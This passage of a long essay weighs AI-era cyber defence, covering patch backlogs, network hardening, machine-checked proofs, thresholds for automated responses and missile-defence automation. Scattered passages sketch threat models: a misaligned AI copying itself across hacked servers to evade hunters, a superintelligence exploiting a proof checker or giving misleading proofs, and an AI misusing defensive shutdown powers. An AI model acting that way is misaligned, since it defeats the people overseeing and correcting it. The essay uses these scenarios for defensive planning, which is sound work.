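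Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, and large ones can fill it. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and Germany went around it. They suggest that the defence would have fared better if both countries had had twice the resources. Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

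- The attacker gets almost nothing at any point that the defender covers fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- With less investment, the attacker can find at least one point with too little cover.
- One success gives the attacker something worthwhile, and failure everywhere gives it nothing.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor hits its target 90 per cent of the time, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let one through on average, and a hundred fired at a hundred let ten through. More effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because a defender can't pack interceptors around a ship closely enough to stop every missile without the interceptors getting in each other's way.

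### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but the defenders have repaired only five, the attacker can use about 86, instead of about nine if the defenders had repaired every flaw they found. D therefore depends on the number of repairs, which fell well behind the number of discoveries in 2026.

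*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that March and April 2026 were the two busiest months for the public catalogue of known software flaws since it began in 1999. The maintainers of Linux attributed the rise in their own entries to better bug reports, and acknowledged that language models had played a part.

The best public record of the backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let other organisations search important software with its Mythos model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger lists 7,349 of the 37,966 findings, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn reports. The ledger marks 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic has reported another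 4,866 to the software's maintainers and has yet to report the remaining 193.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the number of fixes had grown by 15. At that rate, maintainers would need more than fifty years to work through the 4,866.

The position is probably better than that. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Mythos on their own products, and the flaws they find and quietly patch don't appear in the ledger. Some of the reports are also wrong. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 he had received. He judged that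 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws that the public catalogue credits Anthropic with finding.

Checking candidate flaws takes people's time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic now offers a scanner that maintainers can request, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. These maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves, and they may have even less time to do it.

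An organisation with enough staff can keep up much better. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's figures for its Firefox browser. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, when it was using Mythos Preview, almost twenty times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Mozilla pays its own engineers and sends updates directly to users, so it controls every step from report to repair. The company with the forgotten server in the Saturday story depends on dozens of projects that have neither advantage.

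Patching quickly also carries a risk, because an attacker can hide a new flaw in a patch that looks helpful. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated checks caught about 62 per cent of these malicious patches and attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending. If the checks were independent, an attacker who sent five malicious patches would have a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Maintainers who let an AI approve fixes to clear their backlog could therefore give attackers new ways in.

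Even a patch written quickly and honestly may be installed too late. Suppose defenders' AI finds a critical flaw in a free program that runs half the world's websites. The maintainers might write a patch within a day, but they can't install it, because the servers belong to millions of different owners. Once the patch is published, attackers can look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. They could then exploit it on many servers before the owners install the patch, even though defenders found the flaw first.

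Owners who can't install the patch in time could restrict access to their sites until they have. A big broadcaster could probably turn visitors away for a day, but a small shop that depends on its website might not be able to afford the lost sales.

### Where nobody can push a patch

Mozilla can write a patch once and send it to every user, but defenders of power grids, public opinion and people's health have no equivalent. Each of these cases departs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions differently.

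Defences against disease take years to reach full coverage, since someone has to install filters in every building. But partial coverage helps more against disease than it does on a network. If filters cut transmission by Buterin's factor of 4 wherever they are installed, putting them in the places where half of all infections happen cuts overall transmission by a factor of 1.6. Covering the places where 90 per cent happen cuts it by a factor of about 3.1.

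AI developers can also make biological weapons harder to build. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These safeguards stop a model from helping a dangerous user, but they offer much less protection if the model itself is trying to build the weapon.

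Defenders of power grids and other infrastructure may not be able to list all the points they need to cover. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that small failures in complex systems combine in ways nobody foresees. If the parts are also tightly connected, operators have little time to understand what is happening. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and any pair might fail badly together even if each component is safe alone. Perrow was writing about accidents, but an AI attacker could search for such combinations on purpose. A defending AI with a good simulation of the grid could search for them too, though neither could expect to find them all.

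Jackson's remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. A hospital with its own generator can keep operating when a weak point in the power grid fails, even though the generator protects none of those points.

Persuasion breaks the first condition, because people who have been warned can still believe a lie. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. Filters help, but one that catches 99 per cent of fraudulent messages still lets ten through when a thousand are sent, and ten thousand through when a million are sent.

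A company's 1,000 employees are also entry points. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting a skilled manipulator, the chance that all of them resist is the same 37 per cent as before. Training might improve each person's odds a little. Requiring two people to approve a large payment helps more, because the manipulator has to deceive both. If their judgements are independent, the chance of deceiving a particular pair is one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single employee.

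### Defences that need no fast reaction

The two signatures on a payment protect the company at any hour, however fast the attacker is. Hutchins wants companies to build their networks on the same principle. His main example in the MalwareTech essay is the theft of passwords from a computer's memory, which many intruders use to get from one machine to the next.

When someone logs in to a Windows machine remotely, the machine keeps a scrambled form of the password, called a hash. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who copies it doesn't have to unscramble it. If an IT administrator has logged in to fix an employee's printer, the intruder may find the administrator's hash there and get access to the whole network. Hutchins recommends several measures, each of which blocks this route at a different point:

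- A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps the hashes in a separate compartment, outside the operating system, where the intruder can't read them.
- Another feature, LAPS, gives each machine its own administrator password, so that a password stolen from one doesn't open the others.
- Separated networks stop machines from talking to one another unless they need to, which most employees' computers don't.
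- With minimal privileges, each account can do only what its work requires. The most powerful accounts never log in to ordinary employees' machines at all.

Dividing a network into separate groups greatly reduces the number of machines an intruder can attack directly. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one machine can attack the other 999. If the network is divided into groups of 20, the intruder can attack only the other 19 in its group unless it gets through a guarded connection.

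These measures also give the defender more time, because the attacker has more to do. In the earlier example, the company without AI needed 130 minutes to respond, so it would respond in time if its network held the intruder up for two and a half hours. Where the hash isn't there to steal, being faster doesn't help an intruder on that route.

Several controls together can be very strong if they fail independently. If three such controls each fail 10 per cent of the time, all three fail at once only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if one administrator password can switch off all three, and the intruder has a 5 per cent chance of getting it, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. A company may therefore gain more by stopping its first two controls from sharing a password than by buying a third.

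A control may also be missing without anyone noticing. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that the problems Anthropic's model found in 25 projects included protections that had been silently off. Hutchins wants companies to assume that someone will get in, give testers an ordinary employee's computer and password, and see how far they get. Such exercises would expose some of these failures, and using AI as the attacker could make them cheap enough to run every week.

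Hutchins thinks good preventive measures can close almost every path that attackers take, and that most attackers then look for an easier target. This works against criminals, who mainly want money and can get it elsewhere. But a misaligned AI that needs something from one particular company, such as the weights of a model or control of a data centre, can't switch to an easier target. The measures delay such an attacker and set off alarms, but the company still has to respond.

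Companies have been slow to take these measures, though none of them are new. Hutchins says that executives see hardening as expensive and disruptive, and buy monitoring instead. AI makes much of the routine work cheaper. For example, the small model in the April trial did as well as a leading one on simple networks. But AI can't make an old billing program run without the administrator rights it was given fifteen years ago.

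### What a machine-checked proof covers

Testing can find flaws in a program but cannot show that it has none, because even a 100-byte input has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, too many to test. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves in a stated way on every permitted input. Until recently this was too slow for ordinary software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

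In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote the proofs and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

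Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. If the model makes something up, it has to try again. Nobody has to read the proofs, which avoids the delay with bug reports, where a person has to judge each one. The proving is also done before an attack, so the attacker's speed doesn't matter.

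The guarantee is narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, so a program that calls the same library in a different way gets no guarantee. The proofs establish that the test programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input below 64 megabytes. They apply to a model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, while most servers use other kinds of chips.

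Suppose, generously, that proofs made 239 of the company's 1,000 entry points perfectly secure and that each of the others still had a 0.999 chance of being secure. The chance that none is open would rise from 37 to 47 per cent. As one would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the first few hundred proofs help only modestly, and the large gain comes when few entry points remain unproved.

A program that never crashes can still let the wrong person in if it has a logic bug, meaning that it breaks a rule its developers took for granted, such as that customers can see only their own orders. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A proof can rule them out only if someone has first written the rule down precisely. That takes much less work than writing the proof, but it requires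 a person who knows what the software is for. A proof about a server's code also doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with an old password that still works.

Proofs might be especially useful when people don't trust the AI that writes them, because the checker doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, doubts this would hold against a superintelligence. He expects it to exploit a bug in the checker, or to supply a correct proof of something other than what people think it proves. Kleppmann considers exploiting a bug almost impossible, because the checker is small and has been verified. Misunderstood proofs seem the greater danger, and they don't require a superintelligence, as when a manager hears that 123 libraries are "proved secure" and misunderstands what was proved.

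### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Filters, separated networks and proofs all make targets harder to hurt, whoever the attacker is. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep". He wants most defence to work this way and less of it to involve hunting down every possible threat, which would require some dominant power to surveil everyone. Rival countries wouldn't accept that. A powerful AI might also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack, whereas it would gain little from seizing control of a filter in a school.

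Kokotajlo also prefers armour where there is a choice, but he thinks sometimes there isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could give everyone body armour good enough to make murder impossible. He would decide case by case, and puts superintelligent AI among the threats that armour can't handle.

The attacker with twenty tries had about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If better armour raises the chance of stopping each of the ten steps from 20 to 30 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to 44 per cent. If hunters remove enough attackers to cut the tries from twenty to five, it falls to 43 per cent. So the two approaches can help about equally, and which is better depends on the threat. Armour takes little effort per machine when one patch protects a million of them. Hunting makes more sense when there are few attackers and a very large number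 of things to protect.

Defenders can harden their systems without knowing who is attacking, an advantage the calculation leaves out. Hugging Face closed its routes in July without knowing whose agents it was shutting out. A defender trying to hunt down the attacker would have had to trace the agents to OpenAI, and OpenAI itself didn't do that until 20 July.

Hunting for an AI also has a coverage problem once the AI has copied itself. If 1,000 copies are running on hacked and rented servers, and the hunter finds each with a probability of 0.999, the chance that it finds them all is again 37 per cent. One surviving copy can start copying itself again, so the side that is hiding, which here is still the attacker, has the advantage of needing only one gap.

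This is a reason to act before there is a misaligned AI to hunt, and Kokotajlo's own proposal does so. He thinks the world might tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones at any given time are trustworthy. Buterin's worry applies to that arrangement too, because people who rely on the strongest AI for protection are badly exposed if they have misjudged it. Defences in place before that AI existed would still give them some protection.

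## Deciding which responses to authorise in advance

Hardening won't stop every attack, and the ones that get through may leave no time to ask a person for approval. In the earlier worked example, only the company whose AI acted without approval stopped the average intruder in time. But such an AI will sometimes cut off healthy machines. Whether the risk of such mistakes is acceptable depends on the action, so people have to decide before any attack which actions the AI may take without asking.

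### When acting at once beats waiting

Suppose an alarm has gone off, and the machine can respond now or wait for a person. Let

- p be the probability that the alarm is real,
- L the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is real,
- F the cost of a false response.

Acting at once is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + L).

L covers only the damage that waiting adds. If an attack would cost $3 million in total, but a manager who answers in 20 minutes can still prevent $2 million of that, L is $1 million. A company whose night shift responds quickly has a smaller L, and so less reason to delegate.

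When F and L are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. According to *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), false alarms in power grids, water treatment and financial clearing can cause as much disruption as the attacks, so F and L may be roughly equal there.

Medicine has the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

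The formula assumes that the person decides correctly after the wait. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) compare the error rates of the person and the machine in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. If a tired manager approves one in five false responses, waiting avoids only 80 per cent of F, and the threshold falls. If the manager sometimes rejects a necessary response, L is larger, which also lowers the threshold.

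### How often an alarm is real

The probability that an alarm is real, p, can be much lower than the detector's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 1 event in 10,000 on a network is part of an attack, and the detector flags 99 per cent of attack events and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million events, 100 belong to attacks and set off 99 alarms. The other 999,900 are harmless and set off about 1,000. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so p is about 9 per cent.

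Detecting every attack would barely change this figure, but cutting false alarms by 90 per cent would raise p to about 50 per cent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded for this reason that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers record a million events a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would leave only about 2 per cent of alarms real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained.

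Axelsson doubted that attacks would ever grow as fast as the volume of harmless records. AI attackers might make this happen, at least for a few days. If attacks make up 1 event in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, half of the same detector's alarms are real. So a company that learns of an attack on a close partner can reasonably let its machines act on alarms it would normally leave to a person.

### A laptop and a national network

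Here is the same 9 per cent alarm applied to two responses, with invented costs:

| | Isolate one laptop | Shut down a national network |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false response (F) | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | $1 million | $5 billion |
| Threshold, F / (F + L) | 1% | 17% |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $9,100 | $910 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | $90,000 | $450 million |

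The defenders' AI should isolate the laptop, even though it will be doing so by mistake ten times out of eleven. It should leave the national network running, although an attack there would do far more damage, because shutting the network down by mistake would also be extremely expensive.

Defenders can run another check while they wait. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a second, lower threshold in medicine. A doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats above the higher one. Suppose the network's defenders have a second check that recognises 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. This is a mediocre check, but if it is independent of the first alarm, a positive result raises p from 9 to 47 per cent, well above the higher threshold. Running it is worthwhile even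 if half of the $5 billion is lost in the meantime, because the expected cost is then about $340 million, compared with $450 million for waiting without it.

### Dismissing an alert is also a decision

An automated system that can act on alerts can usually close them too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation of a system that does both, using a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 cases in a median of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the model isolated a machine or account when it was at least 80 per cent confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless and passed the rest to a person. The median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 cases, partly because the model had closed alerts about real attacks.

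The automatic version also cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6, which a company with two analysts might need. But closing an alert requires much more certainty than isolating a laptop. If a review costs $50 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $1 million, the AI should close the alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 20,000. A company can let its AI isolate machines without letting it close alerts.

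Of the model's 16 actions a day, 2 hit something harmless, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95 per cent cut this to 14 actions with 1.3 mistakes, so it stopped about two actions a day, of which roughly 65 per cent were correct. That is a bad trade for laptops, where the threshold is 1 per cent, but it could be a good one where a false response does more than twice as much harm as waiting. It therefore makes little sense to use one confidence setting for every response.

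### The danger of the power itself

A machine with permission to act might misjudge an alarm. It is also dangerous when no alarm has gone off, because it might misuse the permission or an intruder might trick it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that attackers may not need to do the damage themselves if they can get defensive agents to disconnect systems or wipe machines for them.

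Let q be the chance of such misuse in a year and H the harm it would do. If the machine acts on n alarms a year, granting the power is worthwhile only when

n × [p × L − (1 − p) × F] > q × H.

For the laptops, suppose there are 100 alarms a year and 9 are real. Automatic isolation then saves $9 million and wastes $910,000, a net gain of about $8.1 million. If the company has 1,000 laptops, the worst misuse of this power is to isolate them all, which costs $10 million. The power is worth granting unless q is above 81 per cent.

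If the national network had perfect alarms, p would be 1 and there would be no false responses. If an attack that calls for a shutdown came once in 50 years, automatic shutdown would then save an average of $100 million a year. But if an intruder who took over the system, or a misaligned AI running it, could keep the network down for weeks at a cost of $50 billion, the power would be worth granting only if q were below 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500 a year. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, defenders would need about 1,500 years of operation without an incident, added up over all comparable systems. This example doesn't estimate q for today's AI, but if q is above that limit, better alarms can't make the power worth granting, because the example already assumes perfect ones.

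Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, reach a similar conclusion about a less dramatic power, cancelling every login in an organisation at once. In one of their scenarios, clocks drift apart during maintenance and people's one-time login codes stop working. The defending AI mistakes the failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out. By default, Kang and colleagues would not let the AI do this without approval from two people, the security supervisor and the person responsible for accounts. In the meantime, the AI could slow down logins, ask for extra proof of identity or block particular sources.

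### Making a response safe enough to delegate

Defenders can change F, H and p by redesigning the response. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", the actions the machine may take at its own speed and the limits on them. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and the machine is unable to take any that can't wait.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important test, because a mistake that can be undone does less harm. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a set of trials in which researchers let their defending agent delete user accounts. The attacker had usually taken over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine. Disabling a login for an hour is safer to delegate than deleting it, though some accounts are too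 important for an agent to disable even temporarily.

The method for undoing a response also has to work in practice. Ghanem would require a company to test automatic restoration before letting a machine isolate a server that customers depend on. Kang and colleagues would suspend a machine's authority whenever a recovery rehearsal fails or takes too long.

A mistaken shutdown can be kept short if a named person has the authority and the means to restore service. Suppose a false shutdown of the national network costs $1 billion because it lasts a day. If someone could reliably end it after six hours, and the cost fell in proportion, F would fall to $250 million and the threshold to 5 per cent. By the simple formula, the machine should then act on an alarm that is 9 per cent likely to be real. The misuse term would still rule out giving the machine this authority, because an intruder in control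 of the system wouldn't let that person switch the network back on.

Limits on scope reduce H most directly. If the company's AI can isolate at most 20 laptops before a person has to approve more, each misuse costs at most $200,000, and the power is worth having even if it is certain to be misused once a year. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a NATO workshop report, notes that such limits are harder to define for software than for weapons. A weapon has a range, while an agent might affect every device on its network.

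An automatic expiry protects against a mistake that nobody notices. If the machine blocks an address for an hour and nobody renews the block, an innocent customer gets back in, but so does a patient attacker. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, point out that a stolen password can still work after every other trace of the theft is gone, so lifting a restriction early may let the intruder return. A short expiry suits a blocked address, which the attacker can replace anyway. For a password that may have been stolen, it would be better if the system paged a person at the deadline, who must either replace the password or restore the old one.

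Staged responses let the machine act on alarms too weak to justify isolation. Slowing a laptop's connection might cost $200 if the alarm is false and prevent $300,000 of damage if it is real, so it is worth doing when the chance of a real attack is above about 0.07 per cent. The machine can move to a stronger step if the mild one fails. In Boboila and colleagues' tests, a defender with fixed rules kept ending an intruder's session, and the intruder kept logging back in with the same stolen credential. When they added a language model with a memory of the earlier attempts, the model blocked the credential instead.

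Requiring two independent signals raises p before the machine takes a disruptive step. Kang and colleagues describe an AI that sees thousands of files being renamed on an important server and cuts the server off, as it would for ransomware, when staff are in fact moving the files to a new system. A second signal would help only if it had a different cause from the first. A count of renamed files and a measure of disk activity would both jump during a move, whereas a known ransomware program running on the server would point to an attack. Kang and colleagues would also limit the machine to giving advice whenever it has no up-to-date record of planned maintenance.

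For the company in the Saturday break-in, such a rule might let the AI block the forgotten server's outgoing connections for an hour on one strong warning. The AI could also disable the stolen login if a second signal came from the network equipment. Taking the customer database offline would still require a person's approval, so the AI would page the manager and a deputy at the same time. Blocking the server's connections at twenty past two might have stopped the copying without interrupting the shop's sales.

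Some responses can't be safely automated. Boboila and colleagues give the example of changing the password of a Windows network's main administrator account during an attack. The password may be stored in scheduled tasks and services that nobody can reliably list, and staff need the account to repair the network. A machine can still restrict where the account is used.

### Provoking the defence

Any rule that makes a machine act on a signal gives an attacker a reason to fake that signal. The attacker has to spend the effort to fake it, and the defender incurs F as a result.

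MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, describes an old example in *Inducing Account Lockout*. eBay displayed the user name of the highest bidder in an auction. A rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name in the last few minutes, wait for eBay to lock the account, and then place a bid that the locked-out bidder couldn't answer. This takes no programming skill. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that safeguards on language models have the same weakness: attackers can cause false alarms that block legitimate users' requests.

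Attackers can also use false alarms to get a defence switched off. The company with 100 laptop alarms a year has 9 real ones. If an attacker adds 1,000 fakes, the share of real alarms falls to 0.8 per cent, just under the 1 per cent threshold. The company then loses more than it saves by isolating laptops, but if it stops, it is open to the real attack. Axelsson mentions similar advice for burglars, which is to defeat an alarm system in the daytime, when guards are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

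An attacker can also exploit a fixed limit on the number of responses. If the defending AI may isolate only 20 laptops, an attacker can fake infections on 20 and then infect another. When the defending AI reaches its limit, it should therefore page someone and switch to milder responses instead of just stopping.

A thousand fake alarms show that someone hostile is active, even though they are weak evidence about any particular laptop. The best response usually targets whoever is causing the alarms. MITRE recommends that a login system consider the network address that wrong passwords come from, as well as the user name. The eBay rival would then mostly lock out their own computer. It also helps if at least one required signal comes from equipment the attacker is unlikely to control. An intruder with full control of a laptop can write anything in its logs, but needs a separate break-in to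 alter the traffic records on the company's router.

### Where the rule breaks down

All these calculations need a value for p, which depends on how common attacks are, and defenders rarely know that. Axelsson called the probabilities in that paper subjective. Isolating the laptop would still be right if attacks were nine times rarer than assumed. The decision about the national network is much more sensitive to such errors. If attacks made up 1 event in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the alarm would be real about 17 per cent of the time, and shutting down would be about as good as waiting.

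Defenders can improve their estimates for common attacks by checking how many past alarms were real, but there are no past AI takeovers to check against. Rehearsals can show whether a detector catches a simulated takeover, but not how often a real one would happen. They also don't settle what kind of attack defenders are facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. The attacker's identity affects F as well as p, since a drastic response meant for a rogue AI might look like an act of war if the attacker is really another country.

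Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical formula treats the probability of disease and the size of the possible losses as independent. In security, the probability of an attack often depends on the possible losses. An attacker who learns that a company never shuts down its shop during a sale will attack then, when F is highest. Publishing the exact thresholds would make this easier, although the people affected by a false shutdown have a reasonable claim to know when a machine may impose one.

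Those people may not be the ones who set the rule. A network operator might count its own lost revenue in F but not the harm to hospitals that lose their connection, some of them abroad. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* finds that current policy lacks important guardrails for automatic defences whose effects cross borders. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, the research centre where Lohn works, recommends determining thresholds for authorising autonomous agents.

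The formula is least useful when the possible loss has no clear upper limit. If a successful AI takeover counts as a loss of $10 quadrillion, a $1 billion shutdown is justified if it has more than a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing one. Nobody can tell whether the chance of something that has never happened is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion, but the shutdown would be just about justified at the first figure and not at the second. H may be just as large, because a misaligned AI would gain a lot by taking over a machine that can shut down a country's networks. Since both sides of the formula are guesses at enormous numbers, the result depends almost entirely on who makes them.

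People can instead start from the number of false responses they are willing to accept. If a country would tolerate one false shutdown in ten years, and its systems raise 100 serious false alarms a year, at most 1 in 1,000 of those alarms can lead to a shutdown. Engineers then look for the design that stops the most attacks within that limit. Choosing the limit is still a political judgement, but voters and ministers can debate how many false shutdowns to accept more sensibly than they can debate the dollar value of human survival.

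## Missile defence: firing without waiting for approval

For more than forty years, armed forces have been deciding what machines may do without approval, because some missiles arrive before a person can decide how to respond. Automated weapons have often been fast enough to stop these missiles. The worst failures came when the weapons, or the people using them, fired at the wrong target.

### Ninety seconds from the horizon

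A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until late in its flight. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. Houthi cruise missiles fly at about 1,100 kilometres an hour (Tollast, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, 2024), so a ship's crew would have about 90 seconds before impact. A missile at three times the speed of sound would leave them less than 30 seconds.

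In that time the crew has to notice the missile, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft, decide to fire, and hit it. In January 2024, a Houthi missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was five or six seconds from impact. A defence official confirmed the engagement in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) but declined to say why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons.

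The frigate USS Stark had a Phalanx too when an Iraqi jet attacked it in 1987. The naval history blog Station HYPO gives the timing. The jet launched its first missile at 21:07, two minutes before impact, and the ship's lookout mistook the launch for a distant vessel. At 21:08 an officer allowed the crew to put the Phalanx on standby. At 21:09 the lookout reported a missile, but nobody told the officer, and the missile hit seconds later. The attack killed 37 sailors. The Phalanx couldn't fire while on standby, though it might have missed anyway.

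Ballistic missiles allow slightly more time. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. According to the slides, failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the figures were 1,000 and ten deaths, a crew following the threshold rule would fire on an alarm that was only 1 per cent likely to be real.

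By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences that could fire under human supervision when an attack left too little time for a person to act, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank.

### What crews set beforehand

Most air defences have a manual mode, in which a person authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the machine fires within limits that people have set. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes the usual sequence. Radar finds an object and measures its path and speed. The system then checks the object against approved engagement zones, which account for the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft. Many systems also send a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

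Three US systems divide the work as follows:

| | Set by people beforehand | Done by the machine in automatic mode | Still open to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's last line of defence | The mode and the limits on what counts as a threat | Finds, tracks and shoots at missiles, then checks whether it hit them | Stopping the gun |
| Aegis, which defends a ship or a group of ships | Rules on which objects it may fire at | Pairs weapons with targets and fires | Overriding the pairing or returning to manual control |
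| Patriot, which defends an area on land | The mode, the criteria for recognising missiles, the IFF codes and whether launchers are ready | Classifies objects and fires | Halting the launch or aborting the missile in flight |

Supervisors often have very little time to use the veto in the last column. With Aegis and Patriot, they have only a few seconds to intervene, according to *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand the screen can't make much use of a three-second veto. Bode and Watts argue that even a rule requiring approval can become this kind of veto when the system runs at machine speed.

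Official descriptions can hide whether a person approves each shot. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that a person had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. But Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a later submission to Parliament, that Phalanx can fire at missiles without immediate supervision once a crew has switched it to automatic. Both statements can be true if "authorise" means switching on the automatic mode.

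In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts the history of its automatic mode. Patriot's designers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft could get in the way there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot fires into lower airspace, which friendly aircraft also use, so when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

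That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for people to manage each step. The Army considered the results a triumph, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. It kept using the automatic mode even after Hawley warned against doing so in a 1992 paper.

### The Tornado: a person approved the shot

On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

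The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It named several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
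- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had not focused on recognising false alarms.

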